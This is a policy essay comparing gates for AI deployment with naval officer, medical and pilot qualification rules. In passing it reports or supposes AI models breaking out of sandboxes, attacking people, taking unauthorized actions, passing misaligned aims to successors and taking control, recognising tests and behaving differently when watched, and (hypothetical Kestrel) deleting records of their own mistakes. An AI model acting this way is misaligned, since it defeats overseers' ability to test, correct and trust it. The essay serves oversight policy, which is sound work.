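Wider access to an AI model also changes the kind of people who use it. Nolla's first 100 acne patients probably resemble the next 400, so the first group's results are a fair guide to the second's. Project Glasswing's partners differ from the public, because a company repairing its own software has no reason to try what a criminal would. Their experience can reveal how the model itself behaves, since an agent that breaks out of its sandbox could do so for any customer, but it provides very little evidence about misuse. Even evidence about a model's own behaviour can come late. When AISI discovered in July that a newer version, Mythos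 5, had attacked real people, approved American organisations had already had access to it for four weeks.

### Which step to guard

METR compares AI companies with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must meet strict security rules long before anyone uses what they produce. It wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to avoid building models they can't handle safely. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. METR also objects to companies announcing a model only on the day of its release, because the public has by then been exposed to the risk without knowing it. Stix and colleagues, of Apollo Research, reach a similar conclusion about internal use.

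AI Futures Notes agrees that internal use needs guarding, and gives a further reason based on how one model builds the next:

1. A company uses a model internally to do AI research, and the model develops a more capable successor.
2. If the first model has harmful aims, or serves only a few people, it can give its successor the same aims.
3. The successor may be able to take control from people once it has public access. By then it may also be able to hide its aims, influence the decision about its own release, or escape.

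When an AI model builds its own successor, the best opportunity for a check is to test the first model, but a gate before public release would test the successor instead. AI Futures Notes illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a model called Agent-4 automates all AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. Humanity dies out in 2030, but a safety test in 2029 would have been too late to prevent it.

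The argument depends on the second step, that a model doing research can pass on its aims. This would be hard to do unnoticed if people still choose the training data and examine the results, but it becomes more plausible as models take over more of the research.

The disagreement is mostly about public release. METR considers tests before release necessary but insufficient. AI Futures Notes is more concerned with their drawbacks, so it warns against delaying only the public release. It argues that as the gap between internal and public models widens, the public and most officials know less about what AI can do, a few people have sole use of the best models, and outside safety researchers have to study weaker ones. It suggests that a limited release probably provides few of the benefits of a full one. It would have preferred Anthropic to release Mythos soon after training, because it did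 not think the model posed a significant risk of global catastrophe.

The gap between a company's best model and the one the public can use grows with both the length of the delay and the speed of progress. If the best model gains two points a month on some index of ability, a four-month delay leaves the public eight points behind. If AI research doubled the rate of progress, the same delay would create a 16-point gap. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before suggests that this is already happening, so a delay that did little harm a few years ago may matter much more now.

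AI Futures Notes extends its criticism to several laws, including California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model to the public. New York will have similar requirements from the start of 2027. AI Futures Notes suspects that such rules may do more harm than good, though it is far from confident. The objection seems stronger against an open-ended delay like that of Mythos than against a reporting rule. A developer can write most of a report while it finishes its tests, so the report need not add much to the gap.

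### Misuse and time for defenders

Public release gives criminals as well as researchers access to a model. AI Futures Notes accepts that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably make the following weeks or months safer. It describes the effect over one to five years as unclear, because people learn about the risks from early releases and more of them can work on defences. Over longer periods, it argues, delay is probably harmful.

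The balance between caution and access also depends on the type of danger. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, which favours caution. But a company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests about biological viruses without hindering many defenders. Refusals work less well for hacking, because people who repair software need to find the same flaws as people who attack it.

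This is the best argument for giving Mythos to selected partners first, but it supports only a limited head start. If the partners fixed half of the remaining flaws each month, they would have fixed about 94% after four months, and a fifth month would add only three percentage points. Rivals also limit how long the head start can last. If Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, attackers may soon get similar abilities from another model, whatever Anthropic decides.

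AI Futures Notes considers a bolder strategy, in which companies always keep public models well behind internal ones to give defenders the largest possible advantage. This might protect against misuse, but it would be expensive and take a lot of discipline. If a company ever abandoned it, the public would face a sudden jump in model ability with little preparation.

Public release has another drawback, which AI Futures Notes calls plausibly the biggest. Other companies can use the new model for their own AI research or train their models on its answers, which speeds up the whole industry. Developers might reduce this effect by blocking research uses, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. AI Futures Notes still guesses that the benefits of release are greater.

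A delay to public release could also be a first step towards limits on internal use, which would be harder to achieve. AI Futures Notes says this is possible, but asks people who support a delay for that reason to acknowledge the motive, at least to themselves.

A rule that ties the two gates together is compatible with most of these concerns. If a company held Heron back from the public for four months to give defenders time, it would also have to keep Heron out of research on more capable models during that time. Its staff and partners could still use Heron to repair software. AI Futures Notes goes further for models that can automate all or nearly all AI research, proposing that companies release them publicly before using them for that research.

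It would also prefer companies to try a new model on lower-stakes work first, which they could do in stages like Utah's. Engineers could approve each of Heron's changes to an unimportant program before it takes effect, then review changes afterwards, and only later let Heron work on the next model. They could collect thousands of supervised cases much faster than Nolla can find patients. But Heron, unlike an acne app, might detect that it was being supervised and behave differently once the engineers stopped checking every change.

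## How armed forces and medical training decide that a person is ready

Armed forces and teaching hospitals also give people more responsibility in steps, and both have long argued over whether each step should depend on time served or on tested skill. The most useful evidence comes from the US Navy, which tested junior officers after two fatal collisions in 2017. The officers had already qualified to take charge of driving a ship, but the Navy found weaknesses in more than 80% of them.

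### Time in rank, joint tours and months of flying

American law limits how fast an officer can rise. The U.S. Code's *Eligibility for consideration for promotion* sets a minimum **time in grade** for each rank. In the Navy, an ensign, the most junior officer, must serve 18 months before promotion, and a lieutenant (junior grade) two years. Lieutenants, lieutenant commanders and commanders must each serve three years before a selection board can consider them, and captains one year. The shortest route from ensign to a first chance of becoming an admiral, without waivers, is therefore:

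1.5 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 13.5 years

Serving these minimum periods only makes an officer eligible for promotion. At the higher ranks, a board must then choose the officer over others. By contrast, a model under annawang's waiting period may start work as soon as the period ends.

Since 2018, the law has also let officers ask to miss a promotion board so that they can finish an assignment, a course or a career requirement delayed by either. The service has to agree, and the officer must not already have been passed over for that promotion. An officer with an unfinished record can therefore wait instead of failing, whereas under OpenAI's proposed review deadline, a model would go through even if its evaluation was unfinished.

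To become a general or an admiral, an officer must also be "joint qualified", meaning trained and experienced in working with the other services. The U.S. Code's *Management policies for joint qualified officers* requires the officer to complete a course at a joint military school and then either complete a full tour in a joint post or show mastery of joint work through other assignments. A full tour lasts at least two years under the U.S. Code's *Length of joint duty assignments*, unless the Secretary of Defense waives the minimum. Until 2008 the U.S. Code required the full tour, so Congress has partly shifted this gate from time served towards competence.

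The joint-duty rules allow exceptions but limit them. The secretary can excuse doctors, chaplains, military lawyers and some scientists from the requirement, for example, but only case by case. Below the rank of general or admiral, waivers of the joint course can't exceed 10% of the officers in a pay grade who become joint qualified that year. A similar cap would suit the emergency exceptions in AI waiting periods, which could otherwise become routine.

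Naval aviators face "flight gates", which determine their pay, not whether they may fly. According to *Monthly Flight Pay*, a page on the Navy personnel command's site MyNavyHR, an aviator who has spent at least 96 months in flying posts by the twelfth year of aviation service keeps receiving monthly flight pay even in a desk job. At year 18, a total of 120 months extends the pay to year 22, and 144 months extends it to year 25. An older statute, *Incentive pay* in the U.S. Code, set the same standard in years, requiring 8 of the first 12 and 12 of the first 18. An aviator who fails a gate moves to pay that depends on current flying, according to *Aviation Incentive Pays*, a guide for Marines on Semper Admin Portal.

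The 96 months count time under orders to a flying post, whether or not the pilot flies. Months would still count for a pilot whose aircraft was under repair all spring, but not for a pilot in a desk job who had special permission to fly. The pay for aviators who have failed a gate has stricter requirements. They must fly four hours a month, or 24 hours in six consecutive months, and can't qualify for a whole year by flying heavily for two or three months.

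| Gate | Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion to the next rank | One to three years in the present rank | Time, followed at higher ranks by a board's judgement |
| Promotion to general or admiral | A joint course, plus a joint tour or equivalent experience | Training completed, plus time or shown mastery |
| Continuous flight pay | 96 months in flying posts by year 12, and 120 or 144 by year 18 | Time in a type of job |
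| Flight pay after failing a gate | 4 hours a month, or 24 in six months | Flying done |

The flight-pay rules do not measure how well anyone flies. The Navy tests flying skill separately, but its surface fleet relied for years on lists of experience, with less testing.

### What the ship drivers had not learned

In the summer of 2017, the destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. The Navy's reviews found that gaps in officers' ship-driving training and experience contributed to the accidents. *Navy Readiness* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes what the Navy changed after the collisions.

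Some of the trouble began in 2003, when the Navy replaced a six-month course for new officers with software they were supposed to study aboard their first ship. This saved about $50 million a year. In 2010 GAO found that the Navy had no way of measuring how the change had affected officers' performance, and recommended that it develop one. The Navy agreed but didn't develop one. It brought back classroom and simulator training late in 2010, and by 2017 officers were getting 174 hours of ship-driving instruction across their first two courses.

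They learned the rest at sea. The most important qualification was as Officer of the Deck, the person who leads the team driving the ship. A candidate had to stand at least 11 watches under instruction, take part in nine special operations such as taking on supplies at sea, and qualify in several other jobs. The ship's commanding officer then decided whether the candidate was ready.

This was a completion-based gate with no common pass mark. The Navy specified which activities a candidate had to take part in, but each captain set the standard of performance. GAO's auditors met about 225 officers aboard 12 ships and heard that the results varied. In one group, officers had qualified through classes and simulators without ever standing a watch at sea. In five of the 12 discussions with junior officers, people described colleagues who had qualified on ships under repair, where they had few chances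 to practise anything difficult. Some captains had sent their trainees to other ships for experience and had to rely on another captain's opinion of them.

### Testing officers who had already passed

From January to March 2018, the Navy's school for surface officers assessed 164 officers who had recently qualified as Officer of the Deck. Three inspectors from outside the officer's chain of command conducted each assessment.

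| Result | Officers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No significant concerns | 27 | 16% |
| Some concerns | 108 | 66% |
| Significant problems | 29 | 18% |

The school's officials thought that the 29 probably should not have held the qualification, because they had broken fundamental rules of ship driving, among other problems. Each had a captain's approval. Unlike an inspector, a captain knows the ship and has watched the candidate for months. But captains also need qualified people to fill the watch rota, and they had no common standard for judging candidates.

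The school had written that standard for its inspectors, covering navigation systems, the rules for avoiding collisions, bridge teamwork and handling a ship in heavy traffic. The Navy deferred to captains' judgement, so it had not given them the standard as guidance for qualifying officers.

The school then gave the same assessment to 18 students from trial runs of a new course lasting a few weeks. They had never served at sea, yet in some cases they outperformed qualified officers with more than a year's experience. The sample was small, and the comparison probably favours the students because they had just practised these skills. Even so, the officers should have had a clear advantage if their time at sea had included much ship driving.

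### Ten checks and a limit on retakes

In September 2018 the Navy ordered ten checks over an officer's career. The school runs seven of them, the ship's captain two, and the executive officer's superior one. Most of the school's checks combine a 50-question written exam with 45 minutes in a simulator. The simulated traffic is light to medium for a new officer and heavy for someone about to take command.

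Some checks are go/no-go, so an officer who fails can't go straight on to the next job. The Navy planned to make the check after the second ship-driving course go/no-go from 2021. Failing some of the other checks leads to extra training or bars an officer from advancement.

The Navy also limited retakes of its ship-handling test for future commanders. Department heads, who each run one part of a ship such as engineering, could previously retake the test until they passed. In 2018 the school began allowing only three attempts, and five of the 256 people assessed that year lost the chance to advance. If a weak candidate has a 30% chance of passing each independent attempt, the chance of passing at least once is 97% with ten attempts and 66% with three, so the limit helps, but most such candidates would still pass.

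The Navy also expanded training, with plans to raise the 174 hours to 535 by 2021 and to spend about $467 million on simulators, buildings and courses through 2025.

### Did the officers improve?

GAO thought the new checks were a step in the right direction but that the Navy was about to lose its best means of judging them. The Navy planned to stop the independent spot checks after 2021 and rely on the career checks. Scores from the two would not be comparable because their content, difficulty and chances to retake differed. Officers might also perform differently once a result could end their careers. The first people to take the full new course would not finish their first sea assignment until 2024, after the spot checks had ended.

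AI developers have a similar problem, since engineers may train a model for the test that decides its release. A regulator could keep a second, secret set of tests and use it only to compare one year's models with the next.

By July 2019 the school had assessed another 38 officers and found no improvement on 2018. Navy officials explained that these officers had trained before the new courses began, and that only their awareness of safety had changed. The sample was also too small to show a moderate improvement. If 18% of officers still had significant problems, a group of 38 would contain about seven of them on average, but three or fewer about 8% of the time by chance. So even if training had halved the problem, finding the expected three or four cases would not have been convincing evidence of it.

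The updated online version of GAO's *Navy Readiness* lists the Navy's later steps. Captains received standard criteria in December 2019, the Navy completed a second fleet-wide assessment in April 2020, and all ten career checks were in place by March 2022. By February 2024, a new program had compared the logbooks of more than 1,400 officers with their results on the checks. This comparison matters most for the choice between time and tests because it lets the Navy find out which kinds of experience go with better ship driving. Completing these reforms doesn't by itself show that officers drive better.

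Senior officials told GAO that it could take 16 years or more to learn whether the training had produced better commanding officers, since an officer takes about that long to reach command. GAO replied that most surface officers leave long before then, and that junior officers do most of the ship driving.

### When more months don't mean more practice

The Navy also lengthened an officer's first sea assignment from 24 months to 30, to give people more time to become proficient. *Navy Readiness* (2021), a second GAO report, explains why this might not work. New officers were competing for time on the bridge because the Navy had been commissioning nearly twice as many surface officers as its ships needed. Between 2017 and 2021, ships needed an average of 946 ensigns and had about 800 more than that. In early 2020 the destroyer USS Mustin carried 18 trainees when it needed six. The Navy recruited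 so many because few stayed long enough to become department heads.

A longer assignment can't solve this if total bridge time is fixed. Suppose that each year a ship can offer trainees 2,400 hours on the bridge and takes on eight new officers.

| Length of assignment | Trainees aboard at once | Hours each gets per year | Hours each gets in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 16 | 150 | 300 |
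| 30 months | 20 | 120 | 300 |

Longer assignments don't change the total practice each officer gets, because more officers share the bridge at once. That total equals the hours available per year divided by the number of newcomers per year. To increase it, the Navy would have to recruit fewer officers or find more hours, for instance in simulators.

The same arithmetic applies to a waiting period for AI models. If an agency has 2,400 hours of expert testing a year and companies submit eight models, each model gets an average of 300 hours whether the wait is 30 days or 90. The longer wait means more models are in the queue at once. It can still help when testers need a long unbroken run or time to think.

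Officers can also go through a long career with little practice in a particular skill. Those who train to run the nuclear reactors of aircraft carriers spend about half as much time on ordinary surface ships as their peers, yet can compete for the same commands. One told GAO that they had spent only 36 months of the past 25 years in posts driving or fighting a ship. The Navy later compared these officers' promotion rates, test scores and ship handling while considering whether to change their career path, and GAO reports that the Navy decided to keep it. Time served was a poor guide to readiness here too, this time because half the usual experience was apparently enough.

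Other navies test officers earlier than the US Navy does. France assesses officers' ship driving before their first assignment as ship drivers. Britain's Royal Navy first gives them a training tour on a working warship, and both countries use the international standard for merchant ships. The US Navy qualifies people on the job, which it considers cheaper and which lets them learn on their own ship. AI companies make a similar choice when they decide whether to finish testing a model before or after their own staff start using it, although a trainee on a warship has a qualified officer standing alongside.

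### Doctors, residencies and competence

During a residency, a new doctor trains in a specialty by treating patients under supervision. Residencies normally have a fixed length, which in the United States is three years for internal medicine and five for general surgery. Residents must also satisfy their supervisors, and surgical residents must record a minimum number of operations. Someone who is ready early usually still has to stay until the end.

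Suppose three residents in a three-year programme each perform the same operation 20 times a year but need different amounts of practice to do it safely alone.

| Resident | Operations needed | Fixed three-year training | Advancement on competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | Ready after two years but stays a third | Finishes after two years |
| Ben | 60 | Ready exactly on time | Finishes after three years |
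| Chloe | 90 | Reaches the end 30 operations short | Finishes after four and a half years |

A fixed term delays Ana by a year and may put Chloe's patients at risk. Supervisors can hold Chloe back, but only if they notice the problem and are willing to act on it. Both are harder when everyone is expected to finish in three years.

Canada has gone furthest in changing this nationwide. In 2017 its Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons, which sets the standards for specialists, began introducing Competence by Design, a few specialties at a time. The system divides a residency into four stages, each with a list of tasks that a resident must learn to perform without close supervision, such as assessing a patient before surgery. Supervisors watch the resident at work and record what they see. A committee then reviews these observations and recommends whether the resident should move on.

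A committee can look for a pattern across dozens of observations by many people, whereas a single supervisor may be lenient or may have seen the resident on a bad day. The design resembles the Navy's use of outside inspectors, but it judges residents on their ordinary work instead of one examination.

In practice, Canada's system is a hybrid. Most residents still train for about the usual number of years, partly because hospitals need them to staff wards and their next jobs usually start on fixed dates. A few smaller programmes have let the length vary more. An orthopaedic surgery programme that began in Toronto in 2009 let some residents finish in four years instead of five. In the United States, four medical schools tried letting future paediatricians start residency when assessors judged them ready, and found that students reached that point at different times.

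These trials make it plausible that setting the same finishing date for everyone suits few people exactly. They are weaker evidence on whether competence-based training produces safer doctors, because the participants were few and often volunteers, and much of the research measured whether programmes had carried out the new assessments or whether residents received more feedback. Comparing patients' later outcomes takes years, as does comparing how naval commanders later perform.

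Critics mostly object to the workload. Canadian residents have complained about chasing busy supervisors for assessments, and supervisors have complained about having too many forms to fill in. If a hospital has 40 residents who each need three observations a week, and each observation takes ten minutes to write up, senior doctors would spend 20 hours a week on the write-ups, not counting committee meetings. Supervisors who are short of time may tick boxes without giving useful comments. Residents can also make their record look better than their actual performance by requesting assessments only when a case has gone well, or by choosing a supervisor known to be generous.

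An AI company that chose which test results to show a regulator would distort its record in the same way. Medicine's partial remedy is for supervisors to start some assessments themselves without asking the resident. Auditors could likewise draw their own random sample of a model's ordinary work.

### The 1,500-hour rule

Airline pilots in the United States face a gate based on flying hours. In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, after the captain reacted wrongly to a warning that the plane was about to stall. Congress responded with a law that raised the general minimum for airline co-pilots from about 250 hours to 1,500. Former military pilots can qualify with 750, and graduates of approved university courses with 1,000. All must also pass written and flight tests. Yet both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours, so the rule would not have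 kept either out of the cockpit. Its supporters argue that long experience teaches judgement that a short test can't measure. Opponents answer that hundreds of hours in a small plane in good weather teach little about handling an airliner, and that training for stalls and bad weather deals more directly with what went wrong. The lower limits for military pilots and graduates partly reflect this objection, because they allow for the quality of flying hours as well as the number.

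### A model's service record

The Navy's lesson about who should judge readiness is the easiest to apply to AI. Captains had approved all 164 officers, but outsiders using one standard found serious problems in more than a sixth of them. Like a captain, a company that assesses its own model knows the candidate well and has a strong reason to put it to work. Outside inspectors are therefore probably worth having for models too, even if they know the models less well.

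The comparison is weaker for waiting periods. The armed forces learn more about an officer from years of service than from an exam, because many people see the officer in different places and under different pressures. A joint tour adds commanders from another service, who have less reason to protect a Navy officer. It is hard to keep up an act for 13 years in front of all of them. A model that spends 60 days in a test environment, watched by the same team, gets little of this scrutiny. To provide more of it, a developer would have to vary the work, the tools and the supervisors during the wait.

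A model can also collect experience much faster than a person. If 96 copies of Heron worked for a month, they would accumulate the 96 months that an aviator needs by year 12. They would receive many more unusual requests than one copy could, but all in the same month, with the same software and the same customers. People need regular practice partly because their skills fade, which is why the Navy won't accept a short period of intensive flying in place of regular flying. Heron doesn't lose skills through disuse, but its trial should still be spread over time because the world around it changes and some faults develop only in long runs.

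Two copies of Heron also have the same blind spots, probably, because they have the same weights. Officers differ more from one another. If 18% of officers have a serious weakness, two officers standing watch together will both have one only about 3% of the time (0.18²), assuming that the weaknesses are independent, so one can often catch the other's mistake. A developer that wants one model to check another therefore has a reason to use a different model, preferably with different training.

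This also changes how much is lost when a candidate fails. The Navy lost 2% of the group when it disqualified five of 256 department heads, and its ships still sailed, whereas OpenAI lost the whole workforce that GPT-6.1 Astra would have supplied when it shelved the model. Examiners of AI models will therefore face much more pressure than naval examiners to pass a doubtful candidate.

An officer keeps the same record from post to post, but a new model starts without one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 roughly three months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, about six successors would appear before the first model had been in use for the 18 months that an ensign serves. An earlier model's good conduct is also limited evidence about its successor, since GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than earlier models at staying within its authorised task.

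A new model is more like a recent graduate of a familiar school. The graduate has no work record, but an employer may know how the school's earlier students performed. A regulator could keep a similar record for each developer, including how often its models passed at the first attempt and how many serious faults appeared after release. A developer with a poor record might need to provide more evidence for its next model. The Navy's school used its assessments partly this way, to judge the course as well as the officers.

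In some respects models are easier to examine than people. Anthropic returned Mythos 5 to the moment before a mistake and saw what happened on the next hundred attempts, which inspectors can't do with an officer. Testers can also often read a model's written reasoning, though it may not reveal everything that matters, while inspectors can't read an officer's thoughts. Testing is therefore more informative for a model than for a person, provided the model doesn't behave differently because it recognises the test.

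The Navy's training manual now also specifies when officers must requalify on their own ship because its equipment has changed. The rules for an AI waiting period could likewise specify when a model must requalify because it has been given new tools, even though its hash is unchanged.

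## Choosing between a clock and a test, or using both

The US Navy requires officers to serve a minimum time in each rank and also tests their skill. A rule for AI models could similarly combine a waiting period with tests. Whether this would help depends on where each one fails. The table compares a minimum wait with a list of tests that have published pass marks.

| What matters to an overseer | Minimum wait | List of tests |
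|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can check | The dates, but not whether the company used the model in secret | The scores, but not whether the model behaves the same way in real use |
| How a company can cheat | File a barely trained checkpoint to start the clock early | Press for easy tests, or retry until the model passes |
| Testers find a serious fault | The gate opens on the set date anyway | The gate stays shut, if the list covers the fault |
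| The regulator has too few staff | The rule still works | Safe models wait in a queue, or untested ones go through by default |
| The regulator is hostile to a company | Officials have little to abuse unless they can extend the wait | Officials can choose awkward tests or delay approval |
| Cost to a safe model | Any days left once testing is over | None beyond the testing |

A minimum wait suits a weak regulator because it needs only a calendar, a filed hash and a penalty that companies take seriously. A list of tests needs people who can run them, and for some dangers nobody has written good tests yet. As Khan argues in the review of OpenAI's plan for a federal law, there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would have to develop the methods with the companies it was measuring. A small agency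 in that position might well end up with tests that the companies already pass.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report as saying that the company's most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic was therefore less confident in its assessment of the model in that report than in earlier reports. A list of such tests would give two models the same grade even if one was much more capable.

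Paperwork can mislead a regulator too. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law, SB 53, alongside the policy it uses for its own decisions. A regulator who checked only the compliance framework might learn little about why the company released a model.

The main drawback of a wait is its cost to safe models. Suppose Heron passes its tests on day 10 of a 60-day wait. The other 50 days are worth their cost if:

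*p* × *q* × *H* > 50 × *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the extra time reveals a serious fault, *q* is the chance that someone then acts on it, *H* is the harm this prevents and *c* is the cost of a day's delay. If a day costs $10 million, a 50-day delay costs $500 million. With *p* at 1% and *q* at 50%, the wait is worthwhile only if acting on the fault prevents more than $100 billion of harm. If the law blocked every model with a known serious fault, *q* would be 100%, which would double the expected benefit of the wait and lower that threshold to $50 billion.

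### Simple limits or a judgement of risk

AI Futures Project suggests starting with simple limits before capping a company's overall risk, as judged by outside assessors. The first limit would be a temporary halt to improving frontier models, which the US government could order with almost no preparation. Companies would then either reserve most of their computing power for customers (perhaps 70%) and published safety research (perhaps 25%), or do AI research only with models at least nine months old. The risk cap would come last because it is the hardest to run well.

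The project still considers the risk limit the best of these if assessors do their job properly, partly because it rewards safer methods. Under the nine-month rule, a company that switched to algorithms a tenth as efficient but much safer would slow down and gain nothing, whereas under a risk limit, switching would lower its estimated risk and might allow it to continue. The same goes for expensive monitoring, or for giving a named employee the power to withdraw a dangerous model.

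A risk limit can also slow companies at the right time. A cap on the share of computing power they may spend on research provides most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models can help with safety research.

Companies can pressure the people who assess their risks, and a government can abuse the findings. A limit on computing power is harder to corrupt. It applies to every frontier company, and an official who took a bribe to ignore a violation would be fairly easy to catch, because the company either exceeded the limit or didn't. A risk assessment of one company can also overlook its effect on others. A careful company with poor security might stay within its risk limit while giving less careful rivals something to steal or copy.

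Suppose the limit is a 1% risk a month, and the true risk is 0.5% at one company and 1.8% at another. Accurate assessors would let the safer company continue and stop the other, which is better than slowing both. But if the riskier company persuaded the assessors to halve their estimate, the figure would be 0.9% and the company could continue at full speed. The nine-month rule would have slowed it down. Risk assessment is better than such a rule only when the assessors' errors are smaller than the differences between companies. Nobody knows whether the errors would be that small, because there is so little experience of estimating these risks.

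AI Futures Project is a little too generous to simple limits, though. They leave officials less room for abuse, but a hostile government could still set the threshold for a "frontier" company so that it covered only one firm, or audit that firm far more often than its rivals. Auditors would also have to judge which work counted as AI research.

The project also warns that badly run risk assessments could crowd out rules that are harder to game. One way to avoid this is to keep a simple waiting period in place after adding risk assessments, so that a company that fools its assessors still has to wait.

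### A combined rule

The following rule has a minimum wait, a list of tests and a deadline for the reviewer. Its numbers are invented, except for the 60 days, which is the low end of the wait Amodei recommends.

1. The regulator publishes the tests and pass marks in advance, and consults the public before changing them.
2. On day 0, the developer files the finished model's hash and a description of its tools and memory, and gives the reviewer access. If the developer is late with anything the reviewer needs, the reviewer's deadline moves back by the same number of days.
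3. Until day 60, the company may use the model only for testing. Testers keep some copies working for the whole period, even if the model has already passed every test.
4. The model must pass the whole list. A test without a clear result counts as a failure. The model also fails if testers know of any serious fault that the developer hasn't repaired, whether or not a test was meant to find it.
5. The reviewer answers in writing by day 90. The answer can be yes, no, or yes for certain uses.
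6. If the answer is late, the gate stays shut and the reviewer gets one extension, to day 120. The reviewer must publish which tests are unfinished and why.
7. If there is still no answer on day 120, the developer can go to court. A judge can order a decision within two weeks or appoint another evaluator to finish the work, but can't open the gate.

Step 4 includes a general ban on known faults because a list of tests is slow to change. Khan notes that American agencies have to give notice, take comments and explain their reasons when they change binding requirements. This protects companies from arbitrary rules, but testers who discovered a new kind of fault might wait months for a matching test. The general ban lets the reviewer block the model in the meantime. It also lets a hostile official call a minor fault serious, so the reviewer should have to give reasons for a refusal, and a court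 should be able to examine those reasons.

The extension gives a busy agency more time without letting untested models go on sale. Suppose CAISI again has two teams that each need 20 days per model. If many companies submit models on the same day, the teams can finish eight by day 90 and 12 by day 120. Under OpenAI's plan, with the same 90-day deadline, the ninth model would go on sale without an evaluation. Under the combined rule, the ninth model would wait. After day 120, a thirteenth model could get an outside evaluator.

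### Three models

Suppose three companies each submit a model on the same day. **Wren** is safe and passes every test by day 10. **Kestrel** passes every listed test by day 20, but after 40 days of continuous work it starts deleting records of its own mistakes. **Osprey** recognises tests so often that its testers can't tell how it would behave in real use, and they never reach a conclusion.

The table shows when the gate opens under each rule. The review deadline is the kind OpenAI proposes, where the model passes the gate if the reviewer doesn't answer in time.

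| Rule | Wren | Kestrel | Osprey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wait of 60 days | Day 60 | Day 60, even if testers have seen the fault | Day 60, with no conclusion |
| List of tests | Day 10 | Day 20, and the fault appears in use | Never |
| Review deadline of 90 days | Day 10 | Day 20, and the fault appears in use | Day 90, with no conclusion |
| Combined rule | Day 60 | Shut until the developer repairs the fault and the model passes | Shut, unless the reviewer allows a narrower use |

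Kestrel is the best argument for using both conditions. It would have passed the gate before the fault appeared under the list alone, and after the fault appeared under the wait alone. Under the combined rule, testers are still running Kestrel on day 40, and the reviewer has to act on what they find. But they could easily have missed the fault. If it had taken 70 days to appear, the wait would already have ended, and if testers had taken three weeks to read the records, they would have noticed the day-40 fault on day 61, which is also too late. Checking that a repair has worked takes another 40-day run, unless testers can restart Kestrel from a late point in the old one.

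The wait delays Wren by 50 days without any benefit. The regulator could shorten this delay by setting a different wait for each use. Wren might be allowed to hold short conversations as soon as it passed the tests, while long unsupervised tasks and AI research waited until day 60. Kestrel would then also have reached some customers on day 20, but only in conversations too short for its fault to appear.

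Osprey is the hardest case. Something similar has happened, since OpenAI released Astra after its safety testers couldn't tell whether the model was safe. The combined rule would have refused such a model or limited it, for instance to work in which a person approves each action. The rule gives developers a strong reason to build models that testers can assess. But if every new model recognised tests as well as Osprey does, the rule would effectively ban most new uses, and companies would press Congress to drop the tests that caused the ban.

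Whether Osprey is released depends on who has the burden of proof. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. This would protect well against a hostile official. But the government could hardly prove that Osprey posed an imminent risk when the testers couldn't tell whether it was dangerous, so Osprey would go on sale. Under the combined rule, the developer has to show that the model passes, so Osprey would stay off the market while the testers were unsure.

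### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic is applying a mixed rule to itself. It has delayed pretraining, the first main phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reported that Amodei would extend the delay if the work on safety and security had not gone far enough by then. The rule has no outside reviewer. It also applies earlier than the other gates, before there are new weights to steal.

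Anthropic has given details of how it is using the time. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, in-house replacements for outside software, and checks on whether new training methods are safe and leave models easy to monitor. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. Global News reported that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

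The standard for ending the delay is much less clear. The paragraph announcing the delay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), refers to "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" but gives no test, score or outside judge for it. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough, and that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins.

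There is better evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic disclosed it on 26 October in the documents for its stock market listing, where a false statement can have legal consequences, and Tech Trenches accepts for that reason that something changed. It is harder to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent these weeks on their later training anyway. Someone with a log of the company's computing work could check this.

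Anthropic's stated reasons have also varied. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the October filing said the delay was meant to prevent the theft of weights and intellectual property. Amodei's essay, five weeks later, added alignment as a reason. If the new clusters are secure by January but the company has made little progress on alignment, it will have achieved the filing's purpose but only one of the essay's two. Outsiders don't know whether it would then start training.

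Anthropic's own policy doesn't settle the matter either. Firstpost reported that the February 2026 version dropped a clause requiring the company to pause or delay training if its models' abilities outran its safety controls. The decision in January will therefore be largely voluntary, and Anthropic now has shareholders to consider. The company warned in its filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays to its launches "costly".

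Anthropic has set firmer conditions before. After its models broke into real systems during tests, it paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of this training had resumed by 1 September, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet "exit criteria" before returning to its old work. OpenAI, by contrast, decided in advance that its pause in the same kind of training would last two weeks.

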